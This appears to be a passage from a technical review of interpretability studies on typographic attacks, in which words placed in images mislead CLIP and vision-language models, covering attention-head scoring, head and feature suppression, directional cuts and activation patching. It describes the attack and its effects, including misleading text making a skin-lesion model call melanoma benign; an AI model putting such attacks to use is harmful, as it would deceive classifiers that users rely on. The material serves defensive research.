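In the example above, the weights are 0.6 for the class token and 0.1 and 0.3 for the two patches. Setting α to 0.4 changes them to 0.4, 0.15 and 0.45. Each patch now contributes 1.5 times as much, and their ratio stays one to three. Setting α to 1 gives the patches zero weight, so the head copies only what the class token already holds.

The researchers varied α from 0 to 1 on the ImageNet-100 photographs with added words. The more weight the heads gave to the class token rather than the patches, the less often the attack succeeded. In one illustrated case, a picture of a firearm with the word "banana", the probability of "firearm" rose from 3.2% to 75.4%. This is good evidence that the word reaches the summary through what these heads copy from the patches.

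The heads also seem to make a similar adjustment themselves. Attention weights must sum to one, so when these heads have nothing useful to copy, they put their weight on the class token. Head 5 in layer 6 of ViT-B, which has the highest score in that model, gave more total attention to patches when an image contained added text. On unaltered photographs, its attention to patches fell into two groups, and the higher group contained incidental text such as watermarks and copyright tags. The amount of attention separated photographs with added words from the originals with an AUC of 0.887, meaning that in about 89% of random pairs of one altered and one original photograph, it was higher for the altered one. Some of the errors must come from originals that already contained text.

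### What removing the heads changes

The table shows Hufe and colleagues' results before and after removing the selected heads. They chose the heads without using RTA-100, a benchmark of 1,000 images containing misleading text.

| Model | Heads removed | ImageNet-100 with added words | RTA-100 | Clean ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 | 46.9% → 66.8% | 56.3% → 68.3% | 74.4% → 75.0% |
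| ViT-L | 29 | 51.9% → 72.2% | 54.4% → 71.0% | 79.8% → 79.5% |
| ViT-H | 24 | 54.1% → 75.3% | 53.1% → 68.3% | 83.7% → 83.4% |
| ViT-G | 29 | 46.7% → 68.8% | 50.0% → 62.0% | 83.2% → 82.6% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 | 61.9% → 78.6% | 61.0% → 72.9% | 85.1% → 84.7% |

The gains on Materzyńska and colleagues' 180 photographs of objects with written labels ranged from 9.4 points for ViT-G to 31.1 for ViT-B. The selected heads therefore matter for handwriting on real notes as well as for the computer-rendered words used to find them. The largest loss on ordinary photographs was 1.74 points, for ViT-L on classifying types of aircraft.

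Comparing head removal with blurring gives a rough estimate of how much of the attack passes through these heads. The researchers ran a text detector on the attacked ImageNet-100 photographs and blurred whatever it found, which raised ViT-L's accuracy from 51.9% to 75.1%, a gain of 23.2 points. Removing heads raised it by 20.3 points, or 88% as much. The same calculation gives 92% for ViT-B, 82% for ViT-H, 67% for ViT-G and 88% for ViT-bigG. These percentages are approximate because the detector can miss words and blurring can hide part of the object, but in most of the models a small set of heads accounts for most of the damage.

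Removing the heads also made the models worse at reading, as expected if those heads carry information about text. On IIIT5K, a benchmark of pictures of single words, CLIP has to pick the right word from a short list. ViT-B's accuracy fell from 55.5% to 25.0%, ViT-L's from 65.8% to 35.5%, and ViT-H's from 63.5% to 51.3%. All three models could still read some words, and ViT-H kept most of its accuracy, so some information about words must reach the class token by other routes.

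Hufe and colleagues also tested WhyLesionCLIP, a version of ViT-L for diagnosing skin lesions. Text added to an image could make the model classify a malignant lesion as benign. On one melanoma dataset, misleading text lowered accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and removing the selected heads restored 19.3 of the 22 points lost. On ISIC2019, the dataset used to select the heads, misleading text lowered accuracy from 77.8% to 55.2%, and removing the heads raised it to 70.9%. Accuracy recovered less on two datasets with more diagnostic categories, by 6.8 and 4.9 points. On images without added text, removing the heads raised accuracy slightly on two of the four datasets and by 4.5 points on a third, but lowered it by 0.3 points on ISIC2019.

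### What a head copies from the text

The Typographic Attention Score measures where a head gets its information, but the head's value matrix determines what information it copies from there. A head may attend strongly to the image patches that show a note but copy only the colour of the paper. Liu, Ye and colleagues criticise the score for this reason in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026).

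To examine the content, Liu and colleagues trained sparse dictionaries on the heads' outputs. A head's output is a short vector, 64 numbers long in ViT-B, which may mix several kinds of information. A sparse dictionary approximates the vector as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a much larger set. They trained a separate encoder for every head in the last fifth of the layers, so each feature belongs to exactly one head, which isn't the case when a single encoder covers the whole layer. A shared decoder then combined the features of all heads in a layer to predict what that layer's attention added to the residual stream. At most 128 features could be active at once.

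For each feature, they calculated which patches support it. Let w be the feature's direction and v_j the value vector at token j. The dot product g_j = v_j · w measures how much of the feature the head would pick up from that token. With attention weights a, the head's total for the feature is

b = a₁g₁ + a₂g₂ + ... = aᵀg

The weights come from a softmax over scores s, so raising one score lowers the weights on all other tokens. Differentiating b with respect to the scores gives

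∂b/∂s = a ⊙ (g − aᵀg)

where ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. A token has a positive gradient if it offers more of the feature than the head currently gets on average. Paying more attention to that token would then strengthen the feature.

Take a = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and g = (0, 1, 4). The total is 0 + 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1, and the gradients are

0.5 × (0 − 1.1) = −0.55
0.3 × (1 − 1.1) = −0.03
0.2 × (4 − 1.1) = 0.58

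The first token contributes nothing to the feature, even though it gets the most attention. Only the third token has a positive gradient, and it gets the least attention.

The Text Attribution Score keeps the positive gradients and averages them over the patches that contain text. Its normalised form is

nTAS = TAS(text) / [ TAS(text) + TAS(other patches) ]

If the three tokens in the example are the class token, a patch of background and a patch of text, nTAS is 0.58 / (0.58 + 0) = 1. The attention share used in *Dyslexify* would be 0.2 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.4. The same head therefore appears to focus entirely on text when measured by nTAS, but slightly more on the background when measured by attention share.

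Calculating nTAS requires images with text at known positions. Liu and colleagues also used a measure that needs no added text, the Clarity Score. For the N images that activate a feature most strongly, it is the average cosine similarity between their CLIP vectors:

CS = [1 / N(N − 1)] · Σ_{i≠j} cos(u_i, u_j)

A feature's Clarity Score is higher when the images it responds to are similar. A feature for Siamese cats therefore scores high, while a feature for lettering scores low because it responds to images as different as a shop sign, a book cover and a watermarked landscape. Two features from text-reading heads in ViT-B had Clarity Scores of 0.23 and 0.27, with an nTAS of 0.92 for both. Two from other heads had Clarity Scores of 0.70 and 0.72, with an nTAS below 0.1.

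The Clarity Score fails if the images repeat the same few words, because CLIP places pictures of the same word close together. Adding words from a set of five to the images lowered the correlation between the score's ranking of ViT-H's heads and the measured effect of suppressing each head from 0.28 to zero. Using DINOv2, an encoder trained without captions, to compare the images avoided the problem.

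### Suppressing heads selectively

Liu and colleagues averaged each score over a head's features and selected the heads that stood out from the rest of their layer. For the Clarity Score, these were the heads at least one standard deviation below the layer's mean. They then applied the attention shift from *Dyslexify* with α set to 1, so the selected heads copied nothing from the patches.

They also tried a version that suppresses a selected head only when it responds unusually strongly. On photographs without text, they recorded the mean μ and standard deviation σ of φ, the length of the vector that the head adds to the class token. For a new image, they suppress the head if

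(φ − μ) / σ > θ

If a head normally adds vectors with a mean length of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.4, a length of 2.6 is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. With a threshold of θ = 1, the model would suppress the head for that image, but not for an image that produced a length of 2.2. The researchers chose θ for each model using attacked images that they excluded from the evaluation.

The table gives average accuracy over five CLIP models, from ViT-B to ViT-bigG. PAINT contains 110 photographs of everyday objects with sticky notes. For the synthetic scenes, an image-editing model added misleading words to ImageNet-100 photographs as neon signs, billboards, watermarks and other kinds of text.

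| Heads suppressed | Clean ImageNet-100 | RTA-100 | Materzyńska's photographs | PAINT | Synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| *Dyslexify* selection, rerun | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% | 71.4% |
| Clarity Score, always | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% | 75.3% |
| Text Attribution Score, always | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% | 76.7% |
| Clarity Score, when above normal | 81.4% | 67.7% | 76.8% | 68.4% | 74.8% |
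| Text Attribution Score, when above normal | 81.2% | 69.4% | 73.0% | 70.5% | 76.2% |

The biggest gain was 46.9 points, for ViT-H on Materzyńska and colleagues' photographs. That test has fewer than 200 images, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 39.4 to 54.4 points. The worst loss on clean photographs was 3.3 points, for ViT-bigG with the Clarity Score. Suppressing heads only when they were above normal cut this loss to 0.4 points but also weakened the protection.

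These results don't settle whether attribution identifies text-reading heads better than attention does. In their own paper, Hufe and colleagues used more data to select heads and reported averages of 68.5%, 70.7% and 72.2% on the first three attack benchmarks, which puts them slightly ahead on PAINT. Besides scoring heads differently, the methods select them differently. One adds heads step by step under a limit on clean accuracy, while the other takes every head beyond a threshold. Liu and colleagues compared several ways of ranking heads against the measured effect of suppressing each head alone, but they left out attention share, so they didn't test their criticism directly.

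The attribution method does not need learned dictionaries. The direct gradient ratio, which ranks heads without a dictionary, had a correlation of 0.65 with the measured effects in ViT-B, compared with 0.57 for nTAS. In ViT-H the figures were 0.40 and 0.35. Earlier in the year, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, had calculated the same gradients but replaced the learned features with 16 random directions for every dimension of a head's output. Suppressing the heads this method selected gave average accuracies of 71.7% on RTA-100 and 77.0% on the synthetic scenes, slightly better than with the dictionaries. Text is apparently such a large part of what these heads copy that many random directions pick it up.

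The dictionaries are more useful for the Clarity Score, which depends on features that each respond to one kind of thing. With one dictionary per head, its ranking correlated at 0.71 with the measured effects in ViT-B. With a single dictionary for the whole layer, the correlation fell to 0.49 in ViT-B and from 0.40 to 0.12 in ViT-H.

### Suppressing features in the finished summary

One can also remove text after the heads have delivered it. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, trained sparse dictionaries on the residual stream of ViT-B/32. A sparse autoencoder writes the vector x at a token as

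x = Σ_j f_j(x) · n_j + b + error

where n_j is the direction of feature j, f_j(x) is how strongly it is active, and b is a constant. Setting f_j to zero removes that feature and leaves the rest in place.

The last layer's dictionary had 49,152 features. Joseph and colleagues selected the features that became more active by a set margin when words were added to ImageNet-100 photographs. They then added any feature whose direction was similar to that of one already selected, for a total of 495. Removing these features raised accuracy from 66% to 72% on RTA-100, from 63% to 67% on PAINT, and from 54% to 79% on Materzyńska and colleagues' photographs. It lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 0.7 points.

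The 495 features are only 1% of the dictionary, but that figure overstates how localised the text is, because the vectors have 768 dimensions and 495 directions could span more than half of them. Only a fraction of the features would be active for any one image, though. The experiment also can't identify which heads wrote the features, because the residual stream adds the heads' outputs together. Steering worked best in the middle layers in the paper's tests on hair colour and image backgrounds, but the researchers tried only the last layer for typographic attacks.

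Head suppression and feature suppression both considerably weaken the influence of written words, with little loss in object recognition. This is consistent with the "forget to spell" projection, which removed spelling from the final image vector.

### How well defined the reading circuit is

*Dyslexify* and both papers by Liu and colleagues describe the selected heads as a circuit, the interpretability term for a set of components that together perform a particular computation. There is strong evidence that a small number of heads carry much of a written word's influence into the class token, but weaker evidence about which heads belong to the set and whether they do anything else.

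The influence of written words is concentrated in a small number of heads. In the random-direction experiments, Liu and colleagues varied how far a head had to stand out before they suppressed it. Suppressing four heads raised ViT-H's accuracy on RTA-100 from 53.4% to 66.5%. Accuracy was 76.3% with 15 heads suppressed and 75.9% with 24.

Suppressing an arbitrary set of late heads doesn't reliably have this effect. For each of the five models, Liu and colleagues drew 20 random sets of late heads, each as large as the set selected with the Clarity Score. Depending on the model, accuracy on attacked images changed by an average of −5.1 to +7.9 points, and accuracy on clean photographs fell by an average of 3.9 to 11.6 points. Some random sets did help with attacked images, by as much as 16.5 points in ViT-H, and the best of the 20 in ViT-bigG came within 0.2 points of the selected set. These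 random sets may happen to contain several text-reading heads, but results this close show that the selected set has no sharp boundary.

Different searches also find different heads. The head with the highest attention score in ViT-B is in layer 6, halfway through the network. Liu and colleagues searched only the last fifth of the layers, so their set can't include that head. Even so, their set protected ViT-B on RTA-100 about as well as the *Dyslexify* selection did (68.7% and 67.9%). This may be because the word passes through several heads in sequence, with an early head writing a trace of it into the class token and later heads adding to it, or because several heads carry the word in parallel. Neither group tested these explanations by suppressing the early and late heads separately and together.

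How text-reading heads are distributed across layers also varies with model size. Liu and colleagues found them spread fairly evenly through the second half of ViT-B/16, but found almost none between layers 22 and 26 of ViT-H/14. A list of these heads from one model therefore can't be used to locate them in another.

Many of these heads may respond to the look of writing, whatever it spells. When Liu and colleagues replaced the added words with scrambled letter shapes and ranked the heads again by nTAS, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with the original in ViT-B and 0.79 in ViT-H. The score therefore can't distinguish a head that carries the identity of a word from one that only registers the presence of writing. The heads do carry some information about which word is present, since the probes can identify the word and suppressing the heads makes CLIP worse at matching pictures of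 words.

In ViT-B, the method doesn't reliably pick out writing. The added text was in a strip along one edge of the image, and scores computed with the strip blank or filled with a solid colour predicted the effect of suppressing each head about as well as scores computed with real words. Some of the heads labelled lexical may therefore attend to borders. In ViT-H, however, the scores lost most of their predictive value when the strip contained no writing.

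How well an individual head detects text also varies from image to image. In a picture of a boar with the word "cauliflower", the text features of head 7 in layer 10 of ViT-B responded to the word, while those of head 11 in layer 11 covered it only partly. In a picture of a melon with the word "pot", head 11 responded to the word and head 7 did not. These examples suggest that text detection is spread across heads, though two are too few to establish a rule.

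Few heads are as clear-cut as head 8 in layer 22 of ViT-L. Gandelsman and colleagues list the descriptions that best match each head. The list for head 11 in layer 23 starts with the letters N and J but continues with "Serendipitous discovery", "A fin" and "Unusual angle". The list for head 4 in layer 21 includes the letter R along with dogs, a bridge, dramatic skies and castle walls, and the lists for two heads in layer 20 combine a letter with places and city scenes. The method may explain part of this mixture. The pool included descriptions of single letters, and the researchers added more of these after noticing the pattern, but a head that responds to whole words might not match any of them well. Gandelsman and colleagues also caution that some heads may have no coherent role, or may have one only in combination with others.

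Mixed heads would explain why suppression usually reduces accuracy somewhat on clean photographs. If a head carries information about both lettering and castle walls, setting its whole output to zero removes both. Liu and colleagues therefore leave heads with intermediate scores unassigned, which limits the damage but leaves the model open to some attacks. They note that handwriting, heavily warped letters or very low-contrast text might get past the selected heads.

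These experiments also don't explain how CLIP recognizes written words. A head in the second half of the network can copy "taxi" from the patches only if earlier layers have already combined strokes from neighbouring patches into something like letters or a word. Researchers have not traced that step, and their main interventions on CLIP don't affect it, because they change only what the heads add to the class token. The patch tokens still encode the word, and most generative VLMs pass them to the language model.

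## Where text from an image enters the language model

A word written in an image enters the language model at the first layer, in the image tokens. In *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026) translated single image tokens into words. They multiplied each token by a fixed matrix, built from the weights of attention heads that help write out pictured text, and projected the result onto the model's vocabulary. A token from a patch showing the text "PATHWAY" gave the word "pathway", and the method produced sensible words from layer 0 onward. The systematic tests used objects, so the evidence for written words consists only of examples.

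Linear probes can also identify text from a model's early layers. In *Don't Look at the Numbers*, Shalankin (2026) overlaid street photographs with the sentence "Rate this image as X/10", using six different numbers, and trained a probe at every layer to identify the number. In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, the probe was 98.5% accurate at layer 7. In all five models tested, accuracy reached about 94% or more somewhere between layers 4 and 12. The probe only had to distinguish six numbers, but its accuracy clearly shows that these early layers contain information about which number was in the image.

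A model can hold information without using it. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, gave models edited pictures, such as an ostrich with three legs, and asked for a count. Qwen2.5-VL-3B usually gave the familiar number. In 49.8% of those wrong answers, a probe on at least one middle layer gave the true number a probability above 50%. The researchers also copied the state of the prompt's last token from a run on the edited picture into a run on the normal one. Copying it in the first half of the network barely shifted the answer, but the effect more than tripled at layer 27 of 36.

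To explain how a note in an image changes an answer, researchers therefore have to find the layers at which the answer depends on the text and the tokens that carry information from the text to the answer.

### Removing the difference that text makes

Steinberg and Gal investigated depth by comparing photographs with and without their text. They used EgoTextVQA, a set of photographs taken from a person's own viewpoint that contain signs, labels and screens. For each photograph they made a copy in which an inpainting program had replaced the text with plausible background. They ran both versions through a generative VLM and subtracted the activations at each layer:

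Δh = h(original) − h(text painted out)

They then used principal component analysis to find the perpendicular directions along which the differences from 315 photographs varied most. To remove the first N directions p₁ to p_N from a vector h, they subtracted its component along each one:

h′ = h − Σ_i (h · p_i) p_i

Suppose vectors had only two numbers. A token is (13, 16) for a photograph with a sign and (5, 10) for the copy without text, a difference of (8, 6). If the other differences point mostly the same way, the first direction is p = (0.8, 0.6). For the original, h · p = 13 × 0.8 + 16 × 0.6 = 20, so

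h′ = (13, 16) − 20 × (0.8, 0.6) = (−3, 4).

For the copy, h · p = 10, and h′ is again (−3, 4), so later layers receive the same vector for both pictures. The projection changes the copy's vector too, because it removes everything along p, including information unrelated to text.

Steinberg and Gal made this cut at one or more layers, for every token, while the model processed the prompt and wrote the answer. They always found the directions using EgoTextVQA, and tested reading on photographs they had not used for this. The table gives the largest drop in reading accuracy, in percentage points, and the layer where the cut caused it. OCRBench contains many styles of text, and InfoVQA consists of questions about infographics.

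| Model | EgoTextVQA | OCRBench | InfoVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B (36 layers) | 69.6, layer 18 | 30.8, layer 30 | 22.0, layer 4 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B (28 layers) | 62.4, layer 26 | 20.0, layer 26 | 72.0, layer 26 |
| Phi-4-multimodal (32 layers) | 44.3, layer 8 | 4.0, layer 1 | 18.0, layer 10 |
| InternVL3.5-4B (36 layers) | 75.3, layer 2 | 69.0, layer 2 | 29.0, layer 17 |

On EgoTextVQA, Qwen3-VL-4B was most sensitive at layers 16 to 20, around the middle of the network. Qwen3-VL-8B was most sensitive at layer 17, also near the middle, where removing five directions left it with 42.3% accuracy. Phi-4 was most sensitive between layers 3 and 9, and InternVL at layers 2 and 3.

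The directions usually transfer between datasets. Directions learned from street signs and product labels also make the models worse at reading infographics, so the models must represent both kinds of text partly in the same way. Phi-4 is an exception on OCRBench, where it lost only four points even at its most sensitive layer. A search over many layers can produce a drop that small by chance.

### Does the design set the depth?

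Steinberg and Gal attribute the difference in depth to the DeepStack design of Qwen3-VL, since Phi-4 and InternVL receive all visual information at the input. They suggest that Qwen3-VL's early layers are used to take in the extra features, which delays text processing until the middle of the network.

Several of their own results fit this explanation poorly. The most sensitive layer in Qwen3-VL-4B is 18, 30 or 4, depending on the dataset. Qwen3-VL-2B has the same design, but it was most sensitive at layer 26 of 28 on all three datasets. The last extra features enter Qwen3-VL at layer 2, about fourteen layers before the sensitive band starts, though Qwen3-VL-4B does have a smaller peak in sensitivity at layer 2. The three model families also differ in their training data and language models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the design.

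In *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM*, Suharitdamrong, Alex and colleagues (2026) trained models on the same data with the same vision encoder and varied only how the language model received the image. One design placed the image tokens in the input sequence. The other two supplied visual features separately at individual layers, through either cross-attention or the language model's existing attention. Models with image tokens in the sequence did best overall, and their lead was largest on reading and video. The comparison did not include DeepStack.

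Suharitdamrong and colleagues propose that in the first design, where image tokens are part of the sequence, these tokens can attend to one another inside the language model and so combine letters spread over several patches. In the other two designs, image tokens never attend to one another inside the language model. Removing text-heavy training data also lowered the first design's scores on nearly every benchmark, while the other two improved on several. If this account is right, part of the reading happens in the language model, and the encoder's output does not yet contain complete words.

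That would explain why the answer can depend on text most strongly at a later layer than the one where it enters. Information about a sign has to remain in the activations of every layer between the input and the point where the model uses it. If a cut at layer 8 of Qwen3-VL-4B does little harm, the text must still be present in directions that the cut left alone. A depth band therefore marks the layers where a few directions contain most of what the model needs for reading, not the layer where text enters.

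### How much one direction can hold

In Qwen3-VL-4B, the first direction at layer 17 accounted for 72.9% of the variance in the differences between photographs and their text-free copies. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the share was 66–70% across layers 16–20. Steinberg and Gal conclude that the signal for reading is low-dimensional.

Painting out text can change other parts of the picture too. The researchers enlarged each text region by 10% before filling it, so the copy may also lose the edge of a label or part of a screen. To test the effect of the inpainting itself, they tried a different inpainting program and also tried blurring the text instead. The first direction accounted for 71.2% with the other program and 68.4% with blurring, with similar damage to reading. When they painted out random boxes of the same number, size and shape elsewhere in the photographs, the first direction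 accounted for 12.3%, and removing it lowered reading by 0.1 points.

These controls show that the direction doesn't come from traces left by inpainting. But a random patch of road or wall has few of the sharp, closely packed strokes that text has, so the direction could represent how writing looks. Replacing the words with scrambled letter shapes, as Liu and colleagues did for CLIP, would test this.

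A single direction also can't identify a word. It gives each token one number, which could indicate whether writing is present, or how much, but could hardly distinguish thousands of words. The results at layer 17 are consistent with this: removing one direction lowered reading by 32.0 points, removing three lowered it by 41.2, and removing five by 53.6. The identity of the word is presumably spread over more directions than the variance figure suggests. Shalankin's analysis of written ratings found that the first direction accounted for less than 25% of the variance, although the images and the task were different.

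Removing more directions sometimes harmed reading less. Removing one direction from each of layers 16 to 20 lowered reading by 86.1 points, but removing three from the same layers lowered it by only 76.3. Removing five directions at layer 18 lowered it by 72.7 points, while removing five at layers 17, 18 and 19 lowered it by 56.2. Lost text information alone is hard to accept as the explanation, because losing more of it shouldn't make a model read better. Part of the damage probably arises because the removal gives later layers vectors unlike any in their training.

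### What else the cut changes

If the directions carried only text, removing them would not affect other abilities. Steinberg and Gal tested the models on counting objects (CountBench), spatial relations (EmbSpatial) and general questions about photographs (RealWorldQA). The table shows accuracy before and after the cut they selected for each model, and after a later cut in InternVL.

| Model and cut | Counting | Spatial | General |
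|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, 5 directions, layers 17–19 | 91.4% → 95.7% | 81.5% → 79.5% | 75.0% → 76.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, 5 directions, layers 17–19 | 90.2% → 93.1% | 82.0% → 79.0% | 72.0% → 58.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, 5 directions, layer 12 | 90.3% → 95.9% | 78.0% → 72.0% | 66.0% → 60.0% |
| Phi-4, 3 directions, layer 8 | 89.2% → 93.5% | 62.2% → 49.0% | 66.0% → 53.5% |
| InternVL3.5-4B, 1 direction, layer 2 | 78.9% → 69.2% | 69.2% → 25.0% | 64.0% → 42.0% |
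| InternVL3.5-4B, 5 directions, layers 19–22 | 78.9% → 78.4% | 69.2% → 65.5% | 64.0% → 65.0% |

Only Qwen3-VL-4B lost little performance on other tasks after its selected cut. The 8-billion-parameter version lost 14 points on general questions after the same cut, which counts against the suggestion that reading becomes easier to separate from other abilities as models grow.

Steinberg and Gal's cut at layer 2 lowered InternVL's accuracy on every test. Their later cut, which removed five directions at layers 19 to 22, lowered reading by 73.2 points, about as much as the most damaging early cut, but lowered the other tests by at most 3.7 points. Reading in InternVL is therefore mixed with the rest of vision at layer 2 but can be removed quite selectively in the middle of the network, as in Qwen3-VL-4B. Steinberg and Gal take the layer 2 result as a sign that models receiving the whole image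 at the input can't separate reading from the rest of vision, but the later cut suggests that InternVL can.

Counting unexpectedly improved in four of the five models, by 2.9 to 5.6 points. Another cut in Qwen3-VL-4B improved it by 6.9 points. Steinberg and Gal propose that reading competes with other visual processing for room in the residual stream, so removing it makes counting easier. An experiment on attention heads gives this idea some support. When they switched off the 93 heads in Qwen3-VL-4B that attended more to text than to background, reading fell by 8.2 points and counting rose by 5.0. Switching off 93 random heads lowered reading by 2.1 points and counting by 6.8 on average.

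The evidence from the cuts is weaker. If reading interfered with counting, cuts that removed more reading should generally help counting more. Across the 14 cuts the paper lists for Qwen3-VL-4B, the correlation between reading lost and counting gained is slightly negative, at about −0.2. A cut at layer 16 lowered reading by only 13.4 points and raised counting by 4.8, while the cut that lowered reading most also lowered counting by 2.2. Another cut lowered counting by 18.5 points. In Qwen3-VL-2B, removing five directions at layer 12 raised counting by 5.6 points, but removing five at layer 15 lowered it by 29.3.

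The paper's two lists of results for Qwen3-VL-4B also disagree. For five directions at layer 19, the gain in counting is 4.8 points in one list and 0.2 in the other. For three directions at layers 17 to 20, one list shows a gain of 2.1 points and the other a loss of 3.5. These differences are as large as many of the effects. Interference remains a possible but unproven explanation for the gains, partly because Steinberg and Gal don't report whether counting improved more on pictures that contain writing, as their explanation would predict.

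### Two routes from the image to the answer

Steinberg and Gal removed the same directions from every token, so their experiments can't show which tokens carry the text to the answer. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) separated the tokens into groups, but studied objects and positions instead of text.

A generative VLM predicts the first word of its answer from the last token of the prompt. Visual information can reach that token in two ways. On the direct route, the last token attends to the image tokens. On the text-mediated route, information from the image first passes to the tokens of the typed question, and the last token then attends to those tokens.

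To find out which route a model uses, Salazar and colleagues applied activation patching to pairs of images. The images in each pair had the same question but different correct answers, such as a square and a circle with the question "What is the shape of the object in the image?". They kept only pairs for which the model answered both correctly. They then ran the model on the first image while replacing the activations of either the image tokens, the question's tokens, or the last token with those from its run on the second.

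For a patch at a single layer, they measured how far the answer moved towards the second image. If P₁ is the probability of the second image's answer in the normal run on the first image, P₂ its probability in the normal run on the second, and P′ its probability after patching, then

restoration = (P′ − P₁) / (P₂ − P₁)

If "circle" has a probability of 0.02 for the square, 0.96 for the circle and 0.49 after patching, the score is (0.49 − 0.02) / (0.96 − 0.02) = 0.5. A score of 1 means the patched tokens alone determined the answer.

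They also patched the question's tokens at all layers at once. The image tokens then describe the first image and the question's tokens describe the second, so the answer shows which group the model follows. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-4B on simple drawings of coloured shapes and on natural images:

- When naming an object, the model followed the image tokens in 100% of cases for drawings and 96.7% for natural images.
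- For the position of one object relative to another, it followed the question's tokens in 98.0% and 91.4% of cases.
- For the position of a single object within the picture, it followed the image tokens in 100% of cases for drawings, but the question's tokens in 89.9% of cases for natural images.

For questions about the relation between two objects, patching the image tokens at a single early layer changed the answer. In the middle layers, the information moved to the question's tokens, and patching the image tokens no longer had any effect. For object recognition, patching the question's tokens had no effect at any layer.

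Salazar and colleagues suggest that the model switches to a different route for locating an object in natural scenes because they contain other objects, so it first has to find the right one. The larger Qwen3-VL models (8 and 32 billion parameters) and InternVL3.5-4B followed the same pattern. LLaVA-1.5-7B differed mainly in using the question's tokens to locate objects in drawings as well as in natural scenes.

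The prompt can also change the route. For object recognition, the researchers replaced "Answer with a single word" with an instruction that listed the possible answers. Accuracy on drawings stayed at 100%, but patching the question's tokens in the middle layers now changed many answers. Rewording the question without listing the possible answers did not change the route, and listing them did not change the dominant route for the other two tasks.

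### The fallback route

A model may be able to use routes other than its normal one. Salazar and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they replaced the picture with random noise and inserted the activations that the question's tokens had in a run with the real picture, so the model had to answer from the question's tokens alone. Second, they left the picture in place and prevented one group of tokens from attending to another.

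The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-4B when the prompt did not list the answers. The first column of numbers gives accuracy on questions that the model had answered correctly with the real picture. The last two columns give changes in accuracy, in points.

| Task and usual route | Noise image, question's tokens intact | Last token can't attend to image | Question's tokens can't attend to image |
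|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, drawings (direct) | 100.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Recognition, natural (direct) | 81.9% | +1.4 | −2.7 |
| Relations, drawings (text-mediated) | 100.0% | 0.0 | −10.5 |
| Relations, natural (text-mediated) | 94.9% | −1.5 | −34.9 |
| Location, drawings (direct) | 100.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Location, natural (text-mediated) | 95.8% | +3.6 | −18.3 |

Object recognition normally uses the direct route, but blocking that route did not hurt performance. The question's tokens had already collected enough information to identify the object, and the model used that information when it could no longer access the image tokens. With drawings, blocking either route alone made no difference.

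The fallback may be less complete than 100% suggests. Accuracy here counts only which of the permitted answers the model ranks highest. When it had to locate a shape from the question's tokens alone, its preferred word was "center" for 399 of 400 drawings, although the correct direction ranked first among the four permitted words. (With the real picture, "center" was the preferred word for 184 of them.)

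In any ablation experiment, a model that performs as well without a component may still use that component when it is present. An experimenter who had only blocked attention would have concluded that the last token doesn't take an object's identity from the image. Salazar and colleagues argue that such inferences partly explain the contradictory conclusions in earlier research.

The same caution applies to the experiments on CLIP. After Hufe and colleagues removed the text-reading heads from ViT-H, the model could still match many words shown in images to the same words typed as text. The remaining heads may always carry those words, or they may contribute much more once the others are gone. Removal alone can't distinguish these two explanations. Likewise, Qwen3-VL-8B's remaining ability to read after Steinberg and Gal's cut could depend on directions that matter little in the intact model.

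Ablation can also mislead in the other direction. In LLaVA-1.5, preventing the question's tokens from attending to the image lowered recognition of drawn shapes from 100% to 24.5%, the same accuracy as with no picture. Yet patching indicated that the model takes the shape directly from the image tokens. The question's tokens may help the last token attend to the right image tokens without carrying the answer themselves, or blocking them may disrupt the model more generally. A large drop shows that the ablation disturbed something the model needs, but that may not be the information the experimenter meant to remove.

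The blocking experiments also have a gap. Preventing the last token from attending to the question's tokens had little effect in Qwen3-VL-4B, even for relations between objects. However, Salazar and colleagues did not block the special tokens that mark the parts of a conversation, and information may have passed through them. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) supports this possibility. In its experiments, visual information flowed directly only to the last token and to the tokens that mark whose turn it is to speak.

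### Which route written words take

Salazar and colleagues studied three tasks, none of which was reading. Other experiments indicate that when a model has to report a written word, it takes the word directly from the image tokens late in processing.

In *Vision Function Layer in Multimodal LLMs*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2025) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B pictures of single words on blank backgrounds. While the model was writing its answer, they replaced the stored image tokens at one layer with those from a picture of another word. This changed the answer in 92.8% of cases at layer 22 of 28, but had hardly any effect at most other layers. The same procedure had its greatest effect on counting around layer 12 and on locating objects at layer 18. They counted any change in the transcribed text, so the model may not always have written the other word.

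They also deleted the image tokens from the last eight layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and tested the model on standard benchmarks. Its accuracy on TextVQA fell from 82.8% to 15.3%, but its accuracy on POPE, which asks whether a named object is in the picture, barely changed, going from 86.1% to 86.2%. When they deleted the image tokens from the last 16 of the 32 layers in the older LLaVA-1.5-7B, accuracy fell from 47.2% to 18.1% on TextVQA but only from 86.4% to 86.0% on POPE.

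By the time the image tokens disappeared, the other tokens evidently held enough information to confirm that an object was present, but they did not hold the text. The fallback that preserves object recognition therefore seems largely missing for reading. One reason may be that a yes-or-no answer requires little information, whereas a model that writes out a sign has to use the image again for each new piece of text.

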